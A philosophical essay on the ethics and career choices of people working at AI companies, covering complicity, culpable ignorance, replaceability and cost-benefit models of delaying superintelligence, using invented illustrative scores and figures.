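Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed such an account in *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017). They define complicity as a secondary and at least potentially causal contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. People whose involvement could not have had any causal effect on the wrong, such as someone who pardons it when it is wholly in the past, are not complicit.

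*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, applies these categories to technology. A researcher who develops a better facial-recognition algorithm is a contributor to harm that others do with it. Consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. The summary also gives the formula for an accomplice's blame:

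Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the main act was wrong. Contribution depends mostly on how essential the person's part was, how close it came to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person helped make the plan or merely followed it. Shared purpose is how far the person wants what the wrongdoer wants, and someone can deserve blame without it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no responsibility for it, and so deserves no blame.

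To apply the formula to AI, suppose the main wrong is a company's decision to impose an unreasonable risk on everyone by racing to build superintelligence. The table scores three of the company's employees. The pretraining lead helps plan the training runs. The product engineer works on the chatbot's app, whose subscriptions help pay for those runs. The recruiter finds researchers for the pretraining team. The scores are invented and range from 0 to 1, and multiplying the three parts of responsibility is a simplification.

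| | Pretraining lead | Product engineer | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts voluntarily | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knows of contributing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Knows of the wrong | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Responsibility** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Badness** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Shared purpose** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Blame (maximum 2)** | 1.28 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The lead scores by far the highest. Even that score may understate the lead's blame, since the lead is arguably a co-principal rather than an accomplice, like a getaway driver who helped to plan the robbery. The recruiter scores higher than the engineer despite writing no code, because hiring ten researchers probably does more for a training run than improving an app. This depends on what each of them does, and a recruiter who hires accountants would score lower.

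Knowledge can greatly increase the engineer's blame even when the work stays the same. Suppose the engineer reads Coxon's resignation statement, finds it convincing and stays. If responsibility rises to 0.8, blame rises from 0.15 to 0.40, which is more than the recruiter's. Pressure can reduce blame. If losing the job would force the engineer to leave the country, we might halve the score for acting voluntarily, which would halve the blame.

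The formula also assigns too much blame when badness is low. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, the badness might be 0.1 instead of 1. The lead's blame then falls only to 0.70, because badness doesn't affect the part that comes from shared purpose. Wanting to build something almost harmless shouldn't be that blameworthy. Multiplying shared purpose by badness as well would lower the blame to 0.13, which seems much closer to the truth.

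A high score doesn't settle whether someone is blameworthy overall. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the same theory to fertility doctors whose clinics push expensive extras that don't work. They conclude that an accomplice is always blameworthy *pro tanto*, meaning to some extent, but not always overall. A complicit doctor owes a meaningful response, such as challenging the practice, reducing their own part in it, or openly justifying that part while raising concerns. Lepora and Goodin allow that complicity can be the lesser evil, as when an aid agency supplies a warlord because people would otherwise starve. An AI researcher could similarly argue that their work is the lesser evil because of the people AI might save.

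### The case that the benefits justify the risk

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the best case for accepting the risk. Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to extinction risk, still takes it seriously. But about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

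His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average if it is never launched. Superintelligence could let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years. If the chance that AI kills everyone is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

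But few people have to choose between building AI now and never building it. A company or government can wait a year while safety research continues. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. (StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026) projects 63.6 million for 2026.) If AI would end all these deaths, and we count only people alive now, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. The delay would therefore save lives overall only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 82 million expected lives, which is more than the delay would lose, but cutting it to 9.5% would save only 41 million.

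This slightly overstates the cost of waiting, because AI can't save anyone from cancer if it has killed everybody. Let N be the number of people alive, D the number who die in a year, p the present risk and r the amount by which a year's delay reduces it. Launching now leaves (1 − p) × N people alive on average, and launching next year leaves (1 − p + r) × (N − D). Delay is better when

r > (1 − p) × D / (N − D)

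The threshold is 0.69 percentage points if the present risk is 10%, and 0.38 if it is 50%. It would also fall if AI prevented only some deaths. It would fall too if AI gave the people it saved only a few more years, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would also kill children.

The same method can show how long to wait. Suppose the risk is 20% today and each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Waiting pays for ten years, by which time the risk is 7%. The share of people now alive who could expect to survive rises from 80% to 86%. (The best delay is a little shorter in reality, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.)

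Bostrom's own models tend to produce shorter delays, partly because of a questionable simplification. He turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the actual rate. In the example above, a 2.5% rate would justify almost no delay. That rate might be reasonable as an average over many decades, but it exaggerates what people would lose in the next few years. Still, for many of his settings, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it, when researchers can test the real system.

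The threshold for a year's delay is much lower if future people count. Suppose 100 billion people will live after us unless we go extinct. The threshold then falls from 0.75 percentage points to less than 0.06, because extinction would now mean the loss of 108 billion lives, while the delay would still mean the loss of 62 million. Bostrom (2003) had taken this reasoning much further. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if humanity could spread through them, reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By this reasoning, a one-year delay is justified if it reduces the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

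| Who counts | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive | about 0.75 percentage points |
| People now alive and 100 billion later | about 0.06 percentage points |
| Everyone in a future lasting a billion years | about 0.0000001 percentage points |

These figures assume that delay has no dangers of its own. If a year of waiting adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction from nuclear war or engineered disease, it has to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to make extinction less likely overall. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move into secret military programmes, or better chips might accumulate during the pause and cause a dangerous leap when it ends. So for anyone who cares about future people, the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay barely affect the decision, which depends mainly on whether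 the delay would make the world safer.

Counting future people seems right to most of us, at least to some degree. Few parents would be indifferent to whether their grandchildren are ever born. But the defence has trouble even if only living people count, because the calculation treats killing and letting die as equally bad. If AI kills everyone, its makers will have killed them, whereas if someone dies of cancer during a delay, the makers will only have failed to save that person. If doing harm is five times as bad as allowing it, the threshold for waiting falls from 0.75 to 0.15 percentage points. The good that the makers do can't simply cancel this out either. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good doesn't have the special moral significance that doing harm has.

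A defender can reply that this isn't like killing one person to save five others, because the people at risk are the same people who stand to gain. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without asking if the operation is in the patient's interest. This is a good reply, but unlike the unconscious patient, people can be asked whether they accept the risk. Their interests also differ. Bostrom points out that the old and the ill should want AI sooner than the young and healthy, who can wait for better odds. An early launch therefore risks a child's life partly for the sake of an 85-year-old's, and neither has agreed to it.

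The benefits might still justify building superintelligence eventually, but they don't justify building it now if a few years of safety work would reduce the risk by more than the threshold. A capabilities worker who relies on this defence therefore needs a view about how fast the risk would fall and a reason to think their company would wait if waiting were better.

### Culpable ignorance

Many capabilities workers have never thought about whether their work contributes to harm. Ignorance often excuses people, but not if they should have known. Stanbury and colleagues distinguish wilful ignorance, where a person could and arguably should have known, from non-wilful ignorance, where somebody withheld the information. A doctor who doesn't know that a treatment is useless because they never checked is more to blame than one whose supplier hid the results.

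Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) is the classic discussion of such cases. A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby goes blind. The doctor meant well but had failed to read a recent journal article that warned against the treatment. Smith calls this failure a "benighting act" because it left the doctor unaware of the danger. She asks whether the doctor is to blame only for failing to read the article or also for the blindness. If people can be blamed only for what they can control, the doctor seems no more blameworthy than another who skipped the same article but never treated a premature baby.

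Gideon Rosen draws a more radical conclusion in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). He holds that a person who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance, and that they are to blame for the ignorance only if they culpably failed to inform themselves earlier. But they may not have known that they ought to inform themselves, and then we have to ask whether they were to blame for *that* ignorance, and so on. The person is to blame only if this chain ends at a point where they knew they were doing wrong and did it anyway. Rosen thinks we can seldom be sure of finding such a point. One of his examples is a Hittite lord who owned slaves when nobody around him questioned slavery. The lord did something terrible, but may not have been to blame for it.

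Unlike the Hittite lord, an AI researcher in 2026 can hear warnings about the danger from chief executives and from colleagues such as Hubinger and Coxon. A researcher who has heard these warnings and deliberately avoids reading further is to blame even on Rosen's view. It is harder to judge a researcher who is simply incurious and never considers that a warning might apply to their own work. Rosen would probably excuse them, but that seems too lenient because it makes not caring an excuse. We blame a driver who reverses over a bicycle without looking, even if it never occurred to him to look.

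If that is right, employees owe due diligence about their employer. The duty is limited, because people have only so much time to investigate where they work, and it grows with the possible harm and with the person's contribution. The cook need do very little. The recruiter persuades other people to join, and so should know enough to answer a candidate who asks about the risk. The pretraining lead should know the best arguments that the work is dangerous, have an answer to them, and know what the company has promised to do if its safety tests go badly.

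Employees may reasonably rely on colleagues who know more, unless everyone they rely on profits from reassuring them. For example, an engineer who asks the head of the company whether the work is safe, and simply accepts the answer that it is, has done little to check.

### Whether blame punishes true belief

Blaming people more for knowing more has an odd consequence. Suppose two researchers do identical work on the same training run. Anna believes there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone, while Ben has never considered it. Most people would judge Anna more harshly, because she is knowingly taking a terrible risk with other people's lives. They would think better of her if she had stayed ignorant, even though her belief is the more reasonable one and she may have reached it by doing the due diligence that Ben neglected.

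In a reply to *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Søren Elverlin described meeting an Anthropic capabilities developer at a party. (EAs are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible.) The developer put the chance of doom at 50%. Elverlin asked politely about AI safety and concluded that the developer hadn't thought much about it.

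Looking at when each person went wrong solves part of the puzzle. Anna is to blame for the work she does now. Ben, if he had plenty of warnings, is to blame for having ignored them, and his ignorance may be no better than her recklessness. But if Ben's ignorance is innocent, Anna really is more blameworthy, just as someone who knowingly serves poisoned soup is worse than a waiter who has no idea. We blame her for carrying on, not for her belief, since she could have kept the belief and changed jobs.

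Alek Westover argues that if everyone attacks people who have corrected their beliefs but not yet their actions, those people will be tempted to return to more comfortable beliefs. Becoming consistent can take time, he says, and a person may have to correct their beliefs first and their actions later. He ranks holding true beliefs and acting consistently with them first, holding true beliefs but acting inconsistently with them second, and holding false beliefs last. He had criticised Dario Amodei for trying to build superintelligence while putting the chance of something like human extinction at around 25%. He now thinks his past criticism of Anthropic was too harsh, and is glad that Amodei is open about the number.

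This is sensible advice about how to treat people, but it doesn't show that Anna deserves less blame than Ben. Courts often give shorter sentences to defendants who plead guilty, to encourage guilty pleas, but this doesn't mean those defendants are less guilty. The ranking also makes sense only among people who do similar work. A nurse who wrongly thinks AI is harmless, and does nothing to build it, is surely not behaving worse than someone who builds it expecting it to kill everyone.

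There is also a danger of rewarding people for claiming to be worried, because others can't see what Anna believes, only what she says. If saying "I'm very worried about this" protects people from criticism, more people in AI companies will say it, whether or not they believe it. Westover's argument assumes that true beliefs tend to change behaviour in the end, and it gets weaker the longer somebody holds the belief without changing anything. It would be better to welcome the admission and keep criticising the work. Nobody should wish Anna had kept quiet about her 25% estimate, but she should expect to be asked why she still does the work. She might have a good answer, for example that she took the job to reduce the risk, in which case her beliefs and actions may be consistent.

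### Stigma and cooperation

Some critics of AI companies want working for one to become shameful, like working for a tobacco company. They argue that years of trying to influence the companies from inside have failed, that laws are slow, and that shame could make it harder for the companies to hire. Others think that shaming workers would drive away the people who might make AI safer.

Eevee's post took the cooperative side, arguing that members of the movement may criticise organisations but shouldn't criticise one another's jobs unless asked. Eevee had overheard someone at a party jokingly accuse a friend of selling out by working for a large AI safety organisation that was also increasing AI capabilities. Eevee argued that outsiders don't know a person's reasons, that people respond badly to unsolicited advice, and that nobody knows which strategy will work. Many readers thought the post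 covered capabilities workers too, and Eevee added a correction limiting it to safety staff. In the comments, Eevee called it morally wrong for most engineers to choose capabilities research when they had so many alternatives.

The replies were mostly critical. Habryka, who helps run the related forum LessWrong, answered that most of a person's effect on the world probably comes from their career, so it should affect their standing in a community devoted to doing good. Habryka thought no career was as harmful as cutting-edge capabilities work, and didn't want people who did it without a very good reason to be members in good standing. Restricting the rule to safety staff didn't resolve the disagreement, because a company can label a job "AI safety" when the work mainly increases revenue.

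Another commenter, levin, pointed out that Eevee's first two reasons would also protect people who advertise cigarettes. levin also argued that if you politely tell someone their work seems harmful, a thoughtful answer is evidence that they are acting in good faith, and the lack of one is a warning. levin thought that confronting staff at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism and had defrauded its customers, could have been incredibly valuable. Criticism also tells people that others think they are doing harm, which they may not realise.

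This is a good case for criticism, but not for stigma. levin's method works only if the other person feels safe enough to answer honestly. A capabilities worker who expects to lose friends over the answer has a reason to hide doubts or stop having them, which is what Westover fears. Habryka opposed pressuring people with an implied social consensus, but making someone's standing depend on their job inevitably puts some pressure on them. One reader of the exchange wrote that it had made effective altruism look like a sect for the first time.

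Stigma might still be justified despite this drawback if it reduced capabilities work, but none of the participants offered evidence that it would. It probably works best on employees who already care what the critics think, and they are the most likely to raise concerns or refuse a dangerous order. If they leave and the company replaces them with people who don't care, the stigma has made things worse. Larks, another commenter, thought that a good outcome depends on AI workers becoming worried about safety, and that effective altruists who work at these companies can often help with that. But Larks also saw nothing wrong with criticising someone who does great harm for money, and compared it to telling a friend not to drive home drunk.

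The comparison is a good guide to assigning blame. People tell the friend not to drive because of what he is about to do, and they would think it strange to shun everyone who works for a brewery. Similarly, the pretraining lead who has no answer to the 25% question deserves much more criticism than the product engineer, and an executive who breaks a safety promise deserves more than either. A general stigma against AI work would treat all three and the cook alike.

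## What difference one person's career makes

In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) made up a story to criticise utilitarians, the consequentialists who count only well-being. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post will go to a man with no scruples who is likely to push the research along faster than George would. Utilitarians have to say that George should obviously take the job.

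Anna trains models though she believes there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone. Like the older chemist, she could say that if she left, her employer would hire somebody else, perhaps somebody like Ben who has never thought about the danger. Her replaceability is the degree to which another person would do the same work if she didn't.

### The replaceability argument

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) opens with the example of a weapons scientist who has the same excuse. In Anna's case the argument would go like this.

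1. If Anna refuses the job, somebody else will take it.
2. That person will do about as much harm in it as she would.
3. So things will be no worse if she takes it.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
5. So it isn't wrong for her to take the job.

Glover, a consequentialist, accepts premise 4 but thinks the argument usually fails at step 3, because taking a job has effects beyond the work itself. Anna could do something useful instead, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their jobs that way. If colleagues respect her judgement, accepting the job makes the work look more respectable, and refusing it on principle makes the work look slightly less so. She would also sound like a hypocrite if she campaigned against the work while doing it. But a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects, may still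 do better by accepting, and George nearly fits that description.

People often confuse this argument with the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which Glover rejects with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they return, feeling guilty, and each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry, and each bandit is still to blame for a hundredth of the harm, which is one lunch. Similarly, if Anna's work raises everyone's risk by an amount too small to notice, she has still done her share of the total harm. To excuse herself, she would have to argue that somebody else would have done the work.

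William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied the same reasoning to people who do good. In his example, Sophie saves ten lives a week as a charity worker in a poor country. Many people want such jobs, and the next best applicant would save nine, so Sophie's taking the job saves one extra life a week. If she took a lucrative job instead and gave away most of her pay, most of those donations would not have happened otherwise, because the typical person in such a job gives little. MacAskill guesses that a graduate like her could fund two charity workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and that half the good she would have done in the charity job would happen without her. On those guesses, she makes 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much difference by donating.

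MacAskill also argues that it is often even better to earn the money in a morally controversial job, such as engineering for a petrochemical company (though not as a hit man). Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, so if Sophie's replacement would emit as much as she would, her taking the job leaves nobody worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. Part of this argument applies to AI, since an AI that killed everyone would have the same victims whoever trained it. But the argument requires Sophie to do no more harm than her replacement, which is unlikely in a capabilities job. A company tries to hire whoever will improve its models most, so the person it chooses will probably add more to the danger than the runner-up. She could work slowly on purpose. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran his factories inefficiently under the Nazis. Glover considers a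 weapons scientist with this plan and doubts that he could lie all day at work without becoming dishonest elsewhere.

### Putting numbers on it

Let q be what a person would get done in a job, q′ what a replacement would get done, and r the chance that the employer finds a replacement. Then

counterfactual effect = q − r × q′

For Sophie, r is 1 and the effect is 10 − 9 = 1 life a week. Suppose Anna would do one unit of capabilities research a year, her employer has an 80% chance of finding a replacement, and the replacement would do 0.9 units. Her effect is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, so refusing the job would prevent only about a quarter of the research she would have done in it. George's effect can be negative. If he would do one unit of weapons research, and a keener rival would certainly take the job in his place and do 1.5, then George reduces the research by half a unit by accepting.

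Suppose that Anna's friend Clara is considering a safety job, and that all the numbers are the same. Her effect is also 0.28, so 72% of the good she would do in the job would happen without her. If this discount reduces Anna's guilt, it reduces Clara's credit by just as much. This can be hard to accept. In *The bittersweetness of replaceability*, Lila Rieber (2015) recalls that it felt like a punch in the gut. She had planned to save lives by researching infectious diseases, but she was mediocre at laboratory work and would at best have taken a post from somebody about as good.

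Being replaceable probably doesn't reduce a person's credit or blame by 72%. If a firefighter carries a child out of a burning house, the parents owe her their thanks even if a colleague right behind her would have done the same. Similarly, under Kutz's principle of complicity, people are accountable for what their group does, whatever difference they make themselves. The formula is useful for deciding whether to take a job, but it is a poor measure of what people deserve for the work they do in it.

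### How replaceable people are

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had helped to popularise the replaceability argument, retreated from it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The article advised people to be suspicious of anyone who used replaceability to show that a job has little impact, unless that person had analysed the job in detail. It suggested asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and pointed out that someone unusually well suited to a job probably isn't very replaceable.

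The table applies the formula to several jobs. Except in Sophie's case, the numbers are invented.

| Person | q | q′ | r | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sophie, in lives a week | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna or Clara | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Senior researcher with few equals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Engineer whose code AI could write | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |

The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway is weakest for the people who contribute most. Few people could run pretraining at a frontier company, so a pretraining lead who resigns may set the company back by months. An engineer can claim to be replaceable much more plausibly, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and the replacement may be a model the employer already has.

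But AI can also increase the difference one person makes. If researchers who direct teams of AI agents get five times as much done, Anna's output rises to 5 and her replacement's to 4.5, so her effect becomes 5 − 0.8 × 4.5 = 1.4. Her decision then matters five times as much, even though she is as replaceable as before in percentage terms. The same is true of Clara if the agents are as good at safety research as they are at capabilities research.

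The formula also ignores what happens to the person who would have replaced Anna. Suppose he already works for a rival company, where he does the same 0.9 units of capabilities research. He then does 0.9 units at one company or the other whether or not Anna takes the job. If she takes it, she adds a whole unit, so her effect is 1 rather than 0.28. This is also too simple, because if he changes jobs, the rival may hire somebody to replace him, and that person may leave a gap somewhere else. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect".

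Anna's joining adds little if the chain ends with a qualified person who would otherwise have had to leave the field, but almost a whole researcher if it ends with a post that stays empty. So replaceability depends largely on whether jobs or people are scarcer. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, attendees of a February 2026 summit on catastrophic risks broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent rather than money. If they are right, Clara's effect may be closer to 1 than to 0.28, at least if she has the scarce skills. Competition between companies for the best capabilities researchers suggests that the same is true of Anna.

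### Integrity

Williams would object even if every number were right. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and his rival develops the weapons, the rival has done that, not George. Utilitarians treat George's opposition to such weapons as one satisfaction to weigh against others, but it may be part of what his life is about. Williams regards asking George to set that opposition aside because a stranger is keen on weapons as an attack on George's integrity. He concludes that George would be wrong to take the job. But he doesn't think integrity should always come first. In a companion story, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one. Williams suspects Jim should do it.

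Glover thinks people who refuse in such cases can be too possessive about their own virtue, and illustrates this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, but she once gave an onion to a beggar, so an angel holds out an onion to pull her to paradise. Other sinners catch hold of her. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover accepts that we may admire the character of a man who can't bring himself to shoot a villager, but we can do so without thinking he made the right choice.

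MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but argues that few people are in George's position. Many graduates have no deep commitment against the jobs open to them, and some who do are mistaken about what it requires. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, which MacAskill sees as a mark of integrity. Engels is a poor model for Anna, though, because his job funded the cause he believed in, while hers adds to the danger she fears. Her only defense is that somebody else would add nearly as much.

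The story of the onion doesn't count against Anna either. It applies when keeping one's hands clean leaves other people worse off, as Jim's refusal would and George's might. If Anna's replacement would do slightly less capabilities research than she would, and be no more careless, her refusal makes nobody less safe. If she also has a decent alternative, refusing can be worth doing even if it achieves very little.

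### If everyone reasoned this way

Suppose ten people are qualified for a capabilities job and all would prefer that nobody did it. All ten apply, because each expects that one of the others would take the job anyway. The employer can fill the post only because they all expected it to be filled.

The chance of finding a replacement therefore depends on how many people refuse. If the other nine candidates decide independently and each has a chance p of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is r = 1 − p⁹. The last column again assumes that Anna would do one unit of work and her replacement 0.9.

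| Chance that each of the others refuses | Chance of a replacement | Anna's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 95% | 37% | 0.67 |

Anna's refusal achieves almost nothing if half the candidates would also refuse the post, but it may well leave the post empty if nearly all of them would. Refusing is like joining a strike, which does little until many others have joined.

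Glover distrusts the test of asking what would happen if everyone acted as Anna does. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If everyone took weapons jobs, there would be far more weapons, but if everyone took them only when somebody equally good would otherwise do so, there would be no more weapons than before. Versions of the test that leave out what other people will actually do can have terrible implications, such as that a country should disarm because it would be good if every country did. Glover prefers to count what he calls spirals, in which each act makes others more likely. For instance, a small party that gains votes looks more likely to win next time, and so gains more votes.

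In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), the interface designer Andy Matuschak recalls being told that he wasn't important enough for his inventions to speed AI up. He agreed about the direct effect. But young designers look up to him, startups copy his work, and the copies attract investors, so his total effect was larger than it seemed. He also imagined everyone following the rule that AI tools are fine if they are useful and low-risk, and thought that jobs would probably disappear at an unprecedented rate. He couldn't find a workable rule to replace it, so he settled for some personal limits, such as not building anything likely to put people out of work directly. His influence on imitators is the better argument because it is a real effect of his choices, while nobody expects the whole world to adopt his rule.

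Taking the job may also be unfair. Glover thinks that if you stop pushing a car, you wrong the people who then have to push harder, but that not voting puts no extra burden on other voters. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that a person who cares about fairness may object even when nobody has an extra burden. A further problem in Anna's case is that controversial jobs, as MacAskill observes, tend to pay more because fewer people want them, so if she takes one, part of her salary is due to other people's scruples.

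### One more person in a field

The numbers so far concern a single post, but someone choosing a career also needs to know how much a whole field gains from one more person, which depends on how many people it already has. By September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. These figures are rough because they cover organisations known for safety work, which leaves out many academics, and they probably overstate the numbers at some policy institutes that also study other things.

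Capabilities workers are harder to count, because companies don't separate them from the rest of their staff. The 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development are only some of those companies' workers, and not all of the signers do capabilities research. The examples below assume 10,000 capabilities workers.

The first people in a field usually do the most valuable work, and later arrivals do what is left. A common way to represent this is to let a field's value grow with the logarithm of its size:

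V = k × ln(n)

In this model, every doubling of the number of people in a field adds the same value, so going from 1,000 people to 2,000 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. One more person adds about k/n, where n is the number of people and k measures how important the field is. The model implies that someone who joined AI safety in 2022 added nearly three times as much as an equally able person who joined in September 2025.

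Suppose that doubling the safety field would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Then k is 1/ln(2), or about 1.44 percentage points, and the next person to join 1,100 others reduces the risk by 1.44/1,100, or 0.0013 percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 108,000 expected lives saved. If Clara's joining adds only 0.28 of a person to the field, because someone else would probably have done much of her work, the figure is still about 30,000. So even a small effect on the risk can justify a career, provided that the field as a whole makes a real difference to it.

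The same model applies to someone who leaves one field for the other. Suppose that Anna moves from capabilities work to safety work, that nobody replaces her, and that k is the same for the harm capabilities work does as for the good safety work does. Her leaving prevents k/10,000 of harm and her joining adds k/1,100 of good, so about nine tenths of the benefit comes from her joining. Even if doing harm is five times as bad as failing to prevent it, her joining matters more than her leaving. But she may still have a stronger obligation to leave than to join, because leaving is a negative duty and joining is at most a positive one.

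The logarithm is a convenient guess, and sometimes a bad one. A campaign with three members may achieve nothing until it has thirty, so its early recruits can be worth more than the ones before them. A law either passes or fails, and most of its supporters make no difference to the result, though none of them can know this beforehand. Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Matuschak gives the example of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Researchers invented this method to make models do what people want, but it also made them much more useful.

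The model fails more seriously if one more capabilities worker does net harm. In most fields, diminishing returns are a reason to balance different kinds of work, because the first few doctors and the first few bakers are both valuable. But if more capabilities work makes the world worse, nobody should join it for the sake of balance. Each new worker would still do harm in a crowded field, though perhaps less of it. A person can believe this and still agree with Bostrom that AI could save many lives, since the work done so far may have been worth it even if more work at the present speed isn't.

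### Comparative advantage and the Summit survey

A field that needs more people may not need a particular person. Suppose a programmer and a lawyer both want to make AI safer and could produce the following amounts in a year.

| | Technical research | Policy work |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10 | 6 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 4 |

The programmer is better at both. But if a unit of research is worth the same as a unit of policy work, they do the most good when the programmer does research and the lawyer does policy, which produces 14 units. Swapping them would produce only 8. Economists say the lawyer has a comparative advantage in policy work, because she gives up less research per unit of policy work than the programmer does. The programmer should switch to policy only if a unit of policy work is worth more than 10/6, or about 1.7, units of research.

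Some evidence suggests that it is. Before the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, advocacy came first, followed by policy and governance, then corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% of the 58 respondents chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. Some advocates have since argued that the field lacks political will more than ideas.

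Attendees could have put advocacy first simply because so few people do it, even if they thought technical research was just as important. The question was about extra resources, and technical research already had most of the people. Of the 1,100 safety workers in 2025, only about 80 worked at organisations whose main business was advocacy. If the two kinds of work are equally important, the logarithmic model implies that one more advocate adds nearly eight times as much as one more technical researcher. The same reasoning might favour a government department with no AI expertise over Anthropic, where a large share of the safety talent already works.

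The survey has serious weaknesses as a guide to careers. In the comments beneath it, an attendee named Jan complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a cluster of views, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers agreed that an event about extinction would attract people worried about it. They had also recommended that attendees read some memos on the risks before the event, but said many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter doubted that everyone at such a large gathering was a leader.

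A field can be short of some kinds of worker and have enough of others. One respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and run organisations than to recruit juniors. A new graduate who switches to advocacy because of the survey may find that many others have had the same idea, and that the posts are easy to fill. The programmer in the example would need to know both how valuable advocacy is and how good he would be at it. The survey bears only on the value of advocacy, but he could learn more about his own ability by volunteering for a few weekends.

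### Whether to work on AI at all

Some effective altruists have made a much stronger claim, that about 95% of longtermists (people who believe that most of what matters morally lies in the far future) should work on AI. They argue that superintelligence will probably make the future either extremely good or extremely bad, and that no other danger is nearly as likely to cause extinction. They also think that almost anybody can help, including project managers, psychologists, interface designers and writers of realistic fiction about AI.

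The logarithmic model gives a way to check the 95%. If two fields are equally hard to make progress in, the best division of people is the one at which an extra person would add as much to either. That happens when the numbers of people are in proportion to the importance of the fields:

n₁/n₂ = k₁/k₂

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that AI is about three times as likely as engineered disease to cause an existential catastrophe. If these were the only two dangers, and importance depended only on their probabilities, 75% of longtermists should work on AI and 25% on disease. For 95% to work on AI, it would have to be 19 times as important as disease. People who defend the higher figure think Ord greatly overestimated the danger from disease. They also assume that returns barely diminish for the first few thousand people, in which case nearly everyone should work on the most important problem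 until that many people are working on it.

We can infer little about an individual from an average of this kind. One critic of the claim replied that someone very well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce the risk of extinction more by doing that than by working on AI. That seems right. A diplomat who knows the Russian nuclear forces well could be ten times as good at arms control as at any work on AI, and this would outweigh a threefold difference in importance.

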